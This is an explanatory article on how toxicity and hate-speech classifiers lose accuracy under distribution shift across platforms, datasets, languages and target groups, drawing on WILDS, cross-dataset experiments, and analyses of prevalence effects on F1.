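# Distribution shift in toxicity classification across platforms and time, and the WILDS benchmark

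## What a toxicity classifier learns and how its data can shift

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores a piece of text, usually an online comment, by how likely people are to find it toxic. Websites use these scores to sort comments for moderators, warn commenters before they post, and let readers filter what they see. The classifier learns from comments from particular sites and years, which people have labeled by following a particular set of instructions. When a classifier is used on data that differs from the data it learned from, which is called distribution shift, it often makes more mistakes.

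CivilComments-WILDS, the best-known benchmark for toxicity classification under distribution shift, is one of ten datasets in *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020). The training and test data in these datasets, which range from hospital data to satellite images, differ in ways that occur in practice. CivilComments-WILDS measures whether a classifier works equally well on comments that mention different demographic groups, which is a different problem from applying it to a new website or to comments from a later year. Distinguishing these problems requires some notation and careful use of metrics.

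### From comments to decisions

Building a toxicity classifier starts with collecting comments. Shahi and Majchrzak (2025), in *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity*, reviewed 140 publications and found that most of the data came from social media, especially Twitter, whose API used to make collection easy. Researchers typically search for keywords, hashtags or particular accounts, while others scrape the comment sections of news sites. The search terms determine which topics appear in the training data and, largely, how many of the comments are toxic.

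Annotators then judge each comment against a definition. A common one comes from Perspective API, a free scoring service launched in 2017 by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which became the standard tool in research. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably make someone leave the conversation. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers label a corpus of 1.8 million forum comments, choosing between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". This corpus is the source of CivilComments-WILDS. Developers collect several judgements per comment because annotators disagree, and the choice of annotators affects the labels. In *Designing toxic content classification for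 a diversity of perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people and found that those who had experienced harassment were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic.

If six of ten raters call a comment toxic, its label is 0.6, as *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) explains for Perspective. A developer can train on that fraction directly or apply a cutoff, such as one half, above which a comment counts as toxic. The cutoff is convenient, but it gives a comment with a six-to-four vote for toxicity the same label as a unanimous one. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) describe an early system of this kind in *Ex Machina*. They gathered human labels for over 100,000 Wikipedia comments, trained a classifier that did as well as three crowd workers combined, and used it to score another 63 million comments.

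Current classifiers start from a language model already trained on a large amount of text. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes how Jigsaw built one for production. Jigsaw first trained a model to restore missing stretches of text, drawing half of the material from a general multilingual corpus and half from a collection of about 4.6 billion comments and messages. It then fine-tuned the model, continuing the training on a narrower task, with 38 million records that human annotators had labeled for toxicity. The finished classifier outputs a score between 0 and 1.

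Fine-tuning adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the score moves away from the label. Standard training minimizes the average loss over the training examples, which is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). The model can lower this average by using any pattern that predicts the labels, whether or not the pattern is related to rudeness. In the corpus of Borkan and colleagues, 8.00% of all comments are toxic, compared with 28.38% of those that mention homosexuality. A model can therefore reduce its average loss by raising the score of every comment that mentions gay people, including friendly ones.

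Whoever uses the classifier has to pick the threshold that turns its score into a decision. For *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021), researchers collected their own human labels for randomly selected tweets and tuned Perspective's threshold to match. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveys 241 papers that use or study the service and reports that thresholds vary from study to study, often without a stated reason. It also warns against reading Perspective's score as the share of raters who would call a comment toxic. Jigsaw normalizes the scores on a dataset that is half toxic and half non-toxic, unlike real comment sections. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

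### Domains as ingredients of a mixture

*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) defines a domain as a joint distribution *P*(*X*, *Y*), where *X* is the text and *Y* the label. The distribution specifies how often each text occurs and how often each text carries each label. This definition is broader than ordinary usage, in which a domain is a topic, a genre or a website. For example, newspaper comments from 2016 can form one domain and gaming chat from 2024 another.

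Koh and colleagues treat any dataset as a mixture of such domains. Write $P_d$ for the distribution of domain *d* and $q_d$ for its share of the data. Then

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d \qquad\text{and}\qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d .$$

Here the domains stay fixed, and only their proportions change between training and testing. Suppose that 90% of the training comments come from a newspaper and 10% from gaming chat, and that the classifier is right on 95% of newspaper comments and 70% of gaming chat. Its accuracy on new data with the same mix is 92.5%. If gaming chat grows to half of the traffic, accuracy falls to 82.5%.

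This is subpopulation shift, in which every test domain was present in training but the proportions have changed. Nobody knows the future proportions, so researchers usually prepare for the worst ones. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) states the goal as finding the classifier with the lowest loss under the least favourable weights. This is the same as minimizing the loss on the worst group, because a weighted average of group losses is highest when all the weight is on the group with the largest loss. In the example, the relevant number is therefore 70%, regardless of the average. CivilComments-WILDS applies the same reasoning to comments that mention particular identities instead of gaming chat.

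In domain generalization, the test domains do not appear in the training data. If a video site adopts the newspaper's classifier, we can't measure how well it will work there from the training data alone. Its performance depends on how closely the new domain resembles the old ones, and researchers usually score it by the average error on the unseen domains.

The distinction between subpopulation shift and domain generalization is less clear than the definitions suggest. A platform that supplies one training comment in ten thousand counts as seen, though the classifier has learned almost nothing about it. Researchers also use the terms differently. Yang and colleagues treat attributes that never occur in training as a type of subpopulation shift, which Koh and colleagues would call domain generalization.

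### Changes in the text, the prevalence and the labelling rule

Two domains can differ in several ways that the mixture notation does not distinguish. The joint distribution can be factored as *P*(*X*)·*P*(*Y* | *X*) or as *P*(*Y*)·*P*(*X* | *Y*), and each factor can change between domains.

The text can change while the labelling stays the same. Suppose a classifier trained only on newspaper comments is used on a gaming chat, where someone writes "gg ez, uninstall". Annotators for both sites would agree that the remark is a taunt, but the training data contained nothing like it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, call such a change in the inputs covariate shift.

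Prevalence, the share of comments that are toxic, can also change by itself. Suppose 800 of a forum's 10,000 comments are toxic, and a researcher who wants a balanced dataset discards non-toxic comments at random until 800 non-toxic ones remain. The toxic comments are unchanged and the remaining non-toxic ones are a random sample of the originals, but prevalence has risen from 8% to 50%.

Concept shift occurs when the labelling rule changes, so that the same text receives a different label. For example, the comment "What a moronic article" is toxic under one site's guidelines, which count any insult, but not under another's, which count only insults aimed at a person. A classifier given only the text cannot satisfy both. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the rule differed even within Perspective, whose public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away,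 while its instructions for annotators accepted either condition.

The distinctions are less clear in a trained model than in theory, because prevalence also affects how strongly a phrase predicts toxicity. Suppose the phrase "you people" is twice as common in toxic comments as in others. In a half-toxic dataset, two thirds of the comments with that phrase are toxic. At a prevalence of 29%, Bayes' rule gives 45%. A classifier that learned the two-thirds rate will now flag comments that are probably harmless, even though annotators still apply the same standards.

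Real shifts combine all of this, so it helps to know how much each part costs. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a way to divide the bill. Applied to comments, their method would first look for the kinds of comment that both sources share. It does this by training a second classifier to tell the two sources apart and giving most weight to the comments that this classifier cannot place. The rise in loss then splits into a sum:

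- the loss on shared comments minus the loss on all the old data, both under the old labels, which is large when the new source has more of the familiar but difficult comments;
- the change in loss on the shared comments when the new labels replace the old, which captures a change in the relation between text and label;
- the loss on all the new data minus the loss on the shared comments, both under the new labels, which is large when the classifier does badly on unfamiliar comments.

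The repair depends on the kind of shift. Reweighting the old data may be enough for the familiar comments, while a changed relation between text and label may require new labels or extra information, such as the thread around a comment. Unfamiliar comments require new examples. Cai and colleagues tested the method on census records and satellite images, not on comments, and acknowledge that the division between the first and last terms is partly arbitrary. The method also needs some labelled data from the new source, though less than training a new classifier would.

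### What the metrics measure

Recall is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of non-toxic comments that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are.

These definitions apply to the toxic class, but one can compute an F1 for the non-toxic class the same way. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the two, so the rarer class counts as much as the common one. *Hate Speech Detection* (2018) notes that most earlier studies reported micro-averages, which pool all decisions. Since nearly all comments are harmless, a micro-average can be high even when the classifier misses most of the abuse.

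Recall and the false positive rate each look at one class only, so neither moves if the two classes merely change in size. Precision does, and it takes F1 with it. With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and prevalence *p*,

$$F_1 = \frac{2rp}{rp + f(1-p) + p},$$

which is a rearrangement of the formula in *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021).

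An unchanged classifier can have a lower F1 when toxic comments become less common. Suppose its recall is 0.8 and its false positive rate is 0.2. If 500 of 1,000 comments are toxic, it flags 400 toxic comments and 100 harmless ones, so its precision and F1 are both 0.80. If only 290 are toxic, it flags 232 of them and 142 of the 710 harmless ones, so its precision drops to 0.62 and its F1 to about 0.70.

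| Prevalence | Toxic comments flagged, per 1,000 | Harmless comments flagged, per 1,000 | Precision | Toxic-class F1 | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 29% | 232 | 142 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 8% | 64 | 184 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

Macro F1 reduces the effect of prevalence but does not remove it. Accuracy stays constant here only because the classifier is right equally often on both classes. The baseline F1 also changes with prevalence. A program that flags everything gets a toxic-class F1 of 0.67 when half the data is toxic and 0.15 when 8% is. Comparing F1 scores across datasets is therefore of little use unless each score is reported with its dataset's prevalence.

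Balanced test sets are common enough for this to matter. *Automatic Detection of Online Jihadist Hate Speech* (2018) reports an F1 of 82% on equal numbers of hateful and safe tweets, but notes that real traffic probably contains thousands of safe tweets for each hateful one. With a thousand harmless comments for every toxic one, the classifier in the table would raise about 250 false alarms per correct flag.

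One way around the problem is to use a metric that does not depend on prevalence, such as the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random non-toxic one. Borkan and colleagues prefer it because it depends on neither prevalence nor a threshold. However, a good AUC does not guarantee that an existing threshold still works.

The fixed false positive rate in the table is a simplification, because harmless comments are not equally easy to classify everywhere. *HateDay* (2024) studied hate speech on a representative day of Twitter and found that classifiers placed many offensive but non-hateful posts near the top of their rankings for hate speech. In English, Arabic and Portuguese, these posts outnumbered actual hate speech there. Precision was lower when there were more such posts relative to hate speech. A new platform can therefore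 lower precision both by having less toxicity and by having more material that resembles it.

### When the new data is simply harder

A classifier may also score lower on one test set than on another because one platform has more comments that are hard for any classifier, wherever it was trained. Comments can be hard to classify because they are sarcastic, very short or disputed among annotators.

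Calderon and colleagues illustrate this with an example. A model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C, so it appears to lose 15 points in each case. But a model trained on B would score 80 on B, and one trained on C would score 70 on C. Compared with those models, the first model scores 5 points lower on B and 5 points higher on C. They call the 15-point loss the source drop, and the difference from a model trained on the target domain the target drop. The difference between the two drops equals the difference in difficulty between the domains.

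They then measured both drops over more than 14,000 domain shifts, with 21 models and seven language tasks, and concluded that a large source drop often reflects a harder test domain. Among fine-tuned models, the difference in difficulty accounted for at least three quarters of the variance in source drop in five of the tasks, but for only about a third in sentiment classification and less in a related task that ties sentiment to particular aspects of a product. Those two tasks also had the largest average drops. Toxicity classification was not among the seven tasks, and sentiment classification is probably the most similar to it, so one cannot assume that difficulty explains most of a toxicity classifier's drop in performance.

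The remedy is to hold the test data fixed and vary the training data, as Koh and colleagues describe in section 5 of their paper. The cleanest version is to train one model on the original source and another on the same number of examples from the test distribution, then evaluate both on the same held-out test set. Difficulty, prevalence and labelling rule are identical for both models, so any gap in their performance comes from the training data. The drawback is that this requires as many labelled examples from the new source as from the old.

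WILDS uses a mixed-to-test comparison as a practical substitute. It replaces part of the original training set with labelled examples from the test distribution, keeps the total size about the same, and again evaluates on untouched test data. Suppose a classifier trained on newspaper comments scores 0.80 on newspaper comments and 0.70 on gaming chat. If a model trained on a mixture of the two scores 0.72 on the same gaming chat, the shift accounts for about two points of the ten-point drop, and better transfer would recover little. If the mixed model scores 0.79, the shift accounts for nearly the whole drop. The comparison tends to underestimate the loss from shift because the mixed model has to fit both sources at once. In the WILDS dataset for detecting wheat heads in photographs, a mixed model reached 63.3% accuracy on images from new countries, compared with 49.6% for a model trained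 without such images, so a loss of 13.7 points is attributable to the shift itself.

Koh and colleagues found the opposite result in a dataset they left out of the benchmark, records of New York's stop-and-frisk policing. They trained models to predict whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon really had one. Results differed widely between racial groups and between locations, as they would under distribution shift, but models trained specifically on the groups with the worst results did no better on them. The racial groups with the worst results, Black and Hispanic pedestrians, also made up more than 90% of the stops. The researchers concluded that the records for these groups were noisier, possibly because of biased policing. Toxicity data could show the same pattern if a platform's annotators often contradict one another, and changing the source of the training data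 would not fix it.

Koh and colleagues could not run the fixed-test comparison for CivilComments-WILDS because many of the groups are too small to train on separately. They instead compared the average accuracy of standard training, 92.2%, with its accuracy on the worst group, 56.0%. These figures come from different sets of comments, so the 36.2-point gap may include differences in difficulty as well as the effect of the training mix.

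## How accuracy changes on another platform

Researchers estimate how a toxicity classifier's performance changes on a new platform by training it on one labelled corpus and testing it on several others. In these cross-dataset experiments, the F1 score often falls by 20 points or more, but sometimes it hardly falls, and occasionally it rises. Much of this variation comes from differences between the test sets.

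Most of the corpora have labels for hate speech or offensive language, and few have labels for toxicity in Perspective API's sense. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021), a review of this research, defines hate speech as an attack on people for their identity, such as their religion or ethnicity. Offensive language is broader and includes general rudeness and profanity.

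### The cross-dataset experiment

Suppose a researcher has four corpora, A, B, C and D. She splits each into a training part and a test part, and converts all the labels to a common scheme, usually toxic or not toxic. She then trains a classifier on A's training part and runs it on all four test parts. She does the same for B, C and D, which gives a table of 16 scores, with a row for each training corpus and a column for each test corpus. The four diagonal cells hold the in-distribution scores, and the other twelve show how each classifier does on corpora it wasn't trained on.

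Converting the labels takes judgement. The Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID) labels 14,100 tweets by whether they are offensive and whether they target an individual, a group or something else. Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019), in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, counted every offensive tweet as toxic, which makes 33% of OLID toxic. Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, wanted a label for hate speech, so they counted only offensive tweets aimed at groups, about 8% of the dataset. The same classifier would get different scores on these two versions of OLID.

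A new corpus may come from the same platform as the old one. Swamy and colleagues took all four of their corpora from Twitter, and Antypas and Camacho-Collados removed all non-Twitter data from theirs. Because Twitter is the field's main source of data, many published losses in accuracy occur within a single platform and must come from differences in topic, sampling or labelling. Experiments that change the platform usually change those things too.

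### Reading a train-test table

Karan and Šnajder ran the experiment in *Cross-Domain Detection of Abusive Language Online* (2018), using nine English corpora from news sites, Twitter and Wikipedia. Their classifier was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. The table shows their F1 on the toxic class for five of the corpora. For comparison, the row below the classifiers gives the F1 of a program that flags every comment, which depends only on the share of toxic comments in each corpus.

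| Trained on | Newspaper comments | Fox News comments | Tweets, larger set | Tweets, smaller set | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper comments | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Fox News comments | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Tweets, larger set | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Tweets, smaller set | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
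| Flagging everything | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Prevalence | 63% | 28% | 32% | 15% | 10% |

For every test corpus, the classifier trained on that same corpus scores highest, as the diagonal of the table shows. The classifier trained on newspaper comments scores 0.82 on other comments from the same newspaper and 0.42 on comments from Fox News. The lowest score, 0.02, is for the classifier trained on the smaller set of tweets and tested on Fox News comments. A classifier could get that score by correctly flagging only one of the 306 comments in the test set.

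Classifiers transfer much better in one direction than the other between the two sets of tweets, even though both sets are labeled for racism and sexism. The classifier trained on the larger set scores 0.42 on the smaller one, compared with 0.68 for the smaller set's own classifier. The classifier trained on the smaller set scores only 0.17 on the larger one, compared with 0.74 for the larger set's own classifier. The larger set has more than twice as many training tweets and twice the proportion of abusive ones, so its classifier was trained on more kinds of abuse and probably flags tweets more readily.

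Of the 20 scores off the diagonal, only the 0.42 between the two sets of tweets is clearly higher than a program would get by flagging every comment. The newspaper classifier's scores on the other four corpora are all within 0.02 of that baseline, although it looks like one of the better classifiers. It learned from 834 comments, most of them toxic, and probably flagged nearly everything.

A classifier can get a low F1 on a new platform because its threshold is wrong, even if it ranks the comments there reasonably well. This may be why the Wikipedia classifier scores only 0.05 on newspaper comments. It learned from data in which 10% of comments were toxic, so it flags few comments, while the newspaper corpus counts a comment as toxic if even one annotator rated it above 1 on a four-point scale. Karan and Šnajder report only F1, so one can't tell whether the threshold is the problem.

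They concluded that a small corpus from the right source is more useful than a very large one from elsewhere. On Fox News comments, for example, training on about 1,200 comments from the same site gave an F1 of 0.49, while training on 160,000 from Wikipedia gave 0.13. They drew no conclusions from the high scores they got when training on one of their four Wikipedia corpora and testing on another, because some comments appear in more than one corpus.

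### How much of the drop remains on a fixed test set

The newspaper classifier scores 0.82 on newspaper comments and 0.42 on Fox News comments, a source drop of 39 points. Part of that drop occurs because the Fox News comments are hard to classify, since even a classifier trained on them scores only 0.49. The target drop, which is the gap between the two classifiers on the Fox News test set, is 7 points and is not statistically significant with so few test comments. This small gap is weak evidence of good transfer, because flagging every comment scores 0.44, so neither classifier is much use. In the worst pairing of training and test data, the target drop is 47 points, so most of the loss there comes from the transfer itself.

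Swamy and colleagues repeated the experiment with BERT, a language model pretrained on general text, which they fine-tuned on each of four Twitter corpora. One is OLID, and the other three are named after the researchers who collected them. The Waseem and Hovy corpus labels racism and sexism, while the Davidson and Founta corpora label hate speech and offensive or abusive language. Scores are macro F1, and drops are in points.

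| Trained on | Tested on | Macro F1 | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Davidson | 0.53 | 35 | 41 |
| Founta | Waseem and Hovy | 0.60 | 33 | 27 |
| Founta | Davidson | 0.76 | 18 | 18 |
| Davidson | Founta | 0.92 | 2 | 2 |
| Founta | OLID | 0.74 | 19 | 3 |
| OLID | Founta | 0.92 | −14 | 2 |

Founta and OLID show how misleading a source drop can be. A classifier trained on Founta scores 19 points lower on OLID than on Founta, but a classifier trained on OLID does only 3 points better on that test set. The OLID classifier scores 14 points higher on Founta than on OLID. OLID is the harder test set, and either corpus could nearly replace the other for training. Swamy and colleagues point out that the two corpora overlap in content, since the search terms used to collect OLID also match about 6,600 tweets in Founta.

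Yin and Zubiaga summarize these results as a decrease of 2 to 30 points, but in the full table source drops range from −14 to 35 points and target drops from 2 to 41. Every corpus comes from Twitter, so a loss of 41 points can evidently occur without a change of platform.

Davidson and Founta are another pair where transfer works well in only one direction. Training on Davidson lowers the score on Founta by 2 points, while training on Founta lowers the score on Davidson by 18. Swamy and colleagues attribute this to the share of abuse, which is 77% in Davidson and 32% in Founta, and suggest that corpora with more abuse produce classifiers that transfer better. They cite Karan and Šnajder's newspaper corpus as further support, but the classifier trained on it did no better than flagging everything. Yin and Zubiaga's review found the evidence inconsistent. In one experiment, the corpora with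 the least abuse transferred best, and another showed no clear effect.

Target drops can also reflect the amount of training data, since Founta has seven times as many tweets as OLID. *K-HATERS* (2023), which introduces a corpus of Korean hate speech, avoids this problem by training four classifiers, each on 8,367 examples from a different Korean corpus, and testing them all on the K-HATERS test set. The classifier trained on KoLD reached an accuracy of 0.629, only 0.04 below the one trained on K-HATERS. The other two did worse, and one of them, trained on K-MHaS, often labelled offensive comments as normal. With equal amounts of training data, the loss can therefore be small when two corpora apply similar labels.

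More recent work still reports source drops. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, trained a multilingual version of BERT on OLID and tested it on MLMA, a hate speech corpus in English, French and Arabic. They split the loss into two parts. Write $S$ for macro F1 and $L$ for French or Arabic. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{dataset}} = S(\text{OLID}) - S(\text{MLMA}_{\text{English}}), \qquad \Delta_{\text{language}}(L) = S(\text{MLMA}_{\text{English}}) - S(\text{MLMA}_L).$$

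The first part was much larger than the second, so changing the dataset reduced performance more than changing the language did. But the dataset effect includes a large change in the share of offensive posts, from about a third in OLID to 88% in the English part of MLMA. That change alone would lower the macro F1 of a classifier with a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 on both datasets from 0.78 to 0.68. The split also assumes that the dataset effect is the same in every language, although the share of offensive posts is lower in French and Arabic than in English. Ren and colleagues conclude that class balance matters more to transfer between languages than how closely the languages are related.

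Studying the effect of the platform separately requires applying the same labelling rule everywhere. *Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining* (2026) comes close to this. The researchers sampled 500 comments from each of several Chinese platforms and labelled them all under one scheme, with a third person settling disagreements. This makes the platforms comparable with one another, though the labels may still differ from those in COLD, the Chinese corpus on which they had trained their detector. They also measured how far each platform was from COLD, using vocabulary overlap and how easily a classifier could tell the two sources apart. Xiaohongshu, a social media app that COLD does not cover, was the farthest.

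### Which labels transfer better

Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2021) made the largest comparison of labels, in *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models generalize across datasets?* They standardized the labels of nine public English corpora and trained four types of model: BERT, its smaller relative ALBERT, an SVM, and fastText, a simple model based on word vectors. Classifiers trained on the labels "toxic", "abusive" or "offensive" did better on other corpora than those trained on "hate speech".

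Yin and Zubiaga attribute this to disagreement about what hate speech is. They describe a study that represented each label by the average word vectors of its posts. "Hate speech" in the Davidson corpus was far from the racism and sexism labels of Waseem and Hovy, but fairly close to "identity hate" in a corpus of Wikipedia comments. Two corpora can therefore use the same name for different things. Broad labels also tend to be more common than narrow ones, which makes a high F1 easier to reach, so some of their advantage may come from frequency rather than meaning.

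Fortuna and colleagues then trained a random forest on the results of 1,698 classifiers to predict how well a classifier would do, using features of the classifier and the data. A classifier had to do well on its home corpus to do well elsewhere. The choice of training and target labels was just as important, as was the share of words in the new corpus that did not occur in the home corpus. The type of model mattered too. Yin and Zubiaga report that BERT and ALBERT tended to transfer best, but simpler models beat them on some pairs of corpora.

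A high overall score on a broad label can hide failures on particular kinds of abuse. In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020), a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity reached a macro F1 of 0.90 on an out-of-domain test set. But accuracy varied greatly between topics, and the researchers concluded that the Wikipedia data was poorly suited to detecting sexist or racist tweets.

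### Adding data from other platforms

A site with some labelled comments of its own can combine them with a corpus from elsewhere. In a second experiment, Karan and Šnajder did this by giving their classifier three copies of every word feature, one active for both corpora and one for each corpus alone. A word like "moron", which is an insult nearly everywhere, can then get a high general weight. "Fruit" is usually harmless but is a slur for gay men in some places, so it can get a high weight only for corpora from those places. For six of the nine corpora, at least one addition brought a statistically significant improvement. The smaller set of tweets gained most from a corpus of aggressive posts, which raised its F1 from 0.68 to 0.73. For the newspaper comments, every addition made the classifier worse, lowering its score from 0.82 to between 0.61 and 0.78.

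Shahi and Majchrzak (2024), in *Hate Speech Detection Using Cross-Platform Social Media Data In English and German*, tried pooling the data. They labelled 1,892 English and 6,060 German YouTube comments for hate speech, fine-tuned a small version of BERT on 70% of them, and tested it on the rest. They then added other corpora to the training data and tested on the same comments.

Training on English YouTube comments alone gave an F1 of 0.64. Adding Waseem and Hovy's tweets raised it to 0.74, and adding posts from the social network Gab raised it to 0.71. But adding Wikipedia comments lowered it to 0.54, and adding another set of tweets lowered it to 0.51. Shahi and Majchrzak conclude that additional data helps when its content is similar to the target's. Their measurements only partly support this, since the Wikipedia comments were slightly more similar to the YouTube comments than Waseem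 and Hovy's tweets were.

In German, none of the additions helped. YouTube comments alone gave an F1 of 0.71, which fell to 0.62 with one set of tweets and 0.68 with two, but the paper's abstract presents the 0.68 as the best German result. Fewer than 5% of the German comments were hateful, and the researchers balanced the classes by discarding others. That left only about 170 comments for testing, so the three-point difference between 0.71 and 0.68 could easily be chance. Because every classifier in the study trained on some YouTube comments, the results show how extra data affects accuracy on a platform that already has labels. They don't show how a classifier trained only on another platform's data would do.

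The same caution applies to classifiers trained on many corpora. Antypas and Camacho-Collados fine-tuned BERTweet, a relative of BERT pretrained on tweets, on a pool of 58,213 labelled tweets. Its average macro F1 over 12 test sets was 0.70, compared with 0.58 when it was trained on a single corpus of 5,291 tweets. Training on a sample of the pool about the size of that corpus gave 0.69, so most of the gain came from the variety of the data rather than the amount. But the pool included training tweets from all 12 corpora, so these results are in-distribution. On a new set of tweets that the researchers collected and labelled, the model scored 0.61 when trained on the full pool, 0.59 on the single corpus and 0.69 on the small sample.

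### Tests with large language models

A large language model (LLM) can classify comments from instructions in a prompt, without a labelled training corpus. Its source drop is undefined because it has no home corpus to compare with, but we can still measure its target drop.

*Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) compares LLMs with older moderation tools on posts about otome games, which are romance games made mainly for women. On Weibo, a Chinese social network, Perspective API reached an F1 of 0.45, a detector based on COLD 0.33, and OpenAI's moderation service 0.18. DeepSeek-V3, an LLM with a lot of Chinese text in its training data, reached 0.82. The researchers did not train a classifier on Weibo posts, so the target drop is unknown. But DeepSeek's score shows that at least 37 points of the gap between Perspective's score and a perfect one are recoverable, so hard posts or inconsistent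 labels can't explain that part of the gap. On English posts from Reddit, GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at 0.78.

An LLM fine-tuned on one corpus again loses accuracy on others. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025), a generative model fine-tuned on one corpus of implicit hate speech, which avoids open slurs, reached macro F1 scores of 0.64 and 0.71 on two others. The researchers got better results by using LLMs to turn each post into a vector and training a classifier on the vectors. *PersonaHate* (2026) replaces the human-written training corpus with synthetic hate speech. The best classifiers trained on it scored above 0.70 on three of four benchmarks, though these benchmarks define their labels differently.

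Training on the target's own data still helps. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA-3-8B on hate speech data in each of 14 languages and tested every copy on all 14. The fine-tuned models outperformed the prompted ones. The results form a train-test table like Karan and Šnajder's, but for languages instead of platforms.

Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, report figures for a target drop in English. They fine-tuned a separate 4-billion-parameter LLM on each of nine corpora and compared them with GPT-5 mini, which they only prompted. Over 17 tasks, the fine-tuned models averaged 0.68 and GPT-5 mini averaged 0.55. A single model they trained on 36 corpora averaged 0.70, but its training data included all nine target corpora.

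Most of the 13-point gap comes from tasks with detailed or unusual labels, such as identifying the type of sexism or marking the exact words that make a comment toxic. On the five tasks that only ask whether a post is hateful, sexist or offensive, the fine-tuned models averaged 0.77 and GPT-5 mini 0.75. An LLM can apparently recognize abuse in an unfamiliar corpus almost as well as a small model trained on it, but it can't infer the corpus's particular categories. The gap may be somewhat larger on new data, because these test sets have been public for years and GPT-5 mini may have been trained on them.

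The target drop was negative on one of the five tasks, HatEval, a corpus of tweets about women and immigrants. GPT-5 mini scored 0.67 on it, 11 points more than the model trained on HatEval. Yin and Zubiaga report a similar case from before LLMs, in which a BERT classifier trained on a different Twitter corpus did better on HatEval than one trained on HatEval. Training on a corpus therefore does not always give the best score on its test set, and a target drop near zero can mean that the comparison model is weak.

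## Why classifiers fail on new platforms: topics, targets, sampling and labels

Moving to a new platform usually changes the topics, the targets of abuse, the sampling and the labelling rule. To measure how much each change lowers a classifier's performance, researchers have to vary one and keep the others the same.

*Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) compares fastText classifiers trained on six corpora and shows that a change of platform can have little effect. On the tweets in the Founta corpus, the classifier trained on Wikipedia comments reached a macro F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the one trained on Founta itself. But on the Waseem and Hovy corpus, which also comes from Twitter, the Founta classifier scored only 0.65, compared with 0.81 for that corpus's own classifier. The creators of the Founta and Wikipedia corpora started with random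 samples and added posts likely to be abusive, whereas Waseem and Hovy searched for particular terms. The Wikipedia corpus is also five times as large as Founta, which may have helped its classifier.

### Whom the comments attack

In *Causality Guided Disentanglement for Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection*, Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues (2024) compared hate speech datasets from Gab, YouTube, Twitter and Reddit and found a different mix of targets on each. They cite earlier research in which gender was a more common target on YouTube and Reddit, and race on Twitter and Gab. Some of these differences may come from how researchers collected the posts, but if a classifier is trained on Twitter and used on YouTube, attacks on women will probably make up a larger share of the hate speech than they did in its training data.

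In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) measured how much performance drops after such a change. They used four English datasets whose annotators had recorded the target of each hateful post. For each of ten identities, they built a corpus with equal numbers of hateful posts from all four datasets, so that no identity was tied to one platform or labelling rule. Hateful posts made up 30% of every corpus. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on each corpus and tested each model on all ten, averaging over five training runs. The table shows F1 on hateful posts for six of the identities.

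| Trained on hate against | Black people | Latinx people | Jews | Muslims and Arabs | LGBTQ+ people | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Latinx people | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Jews | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Muslims and Arabs | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
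| Women | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

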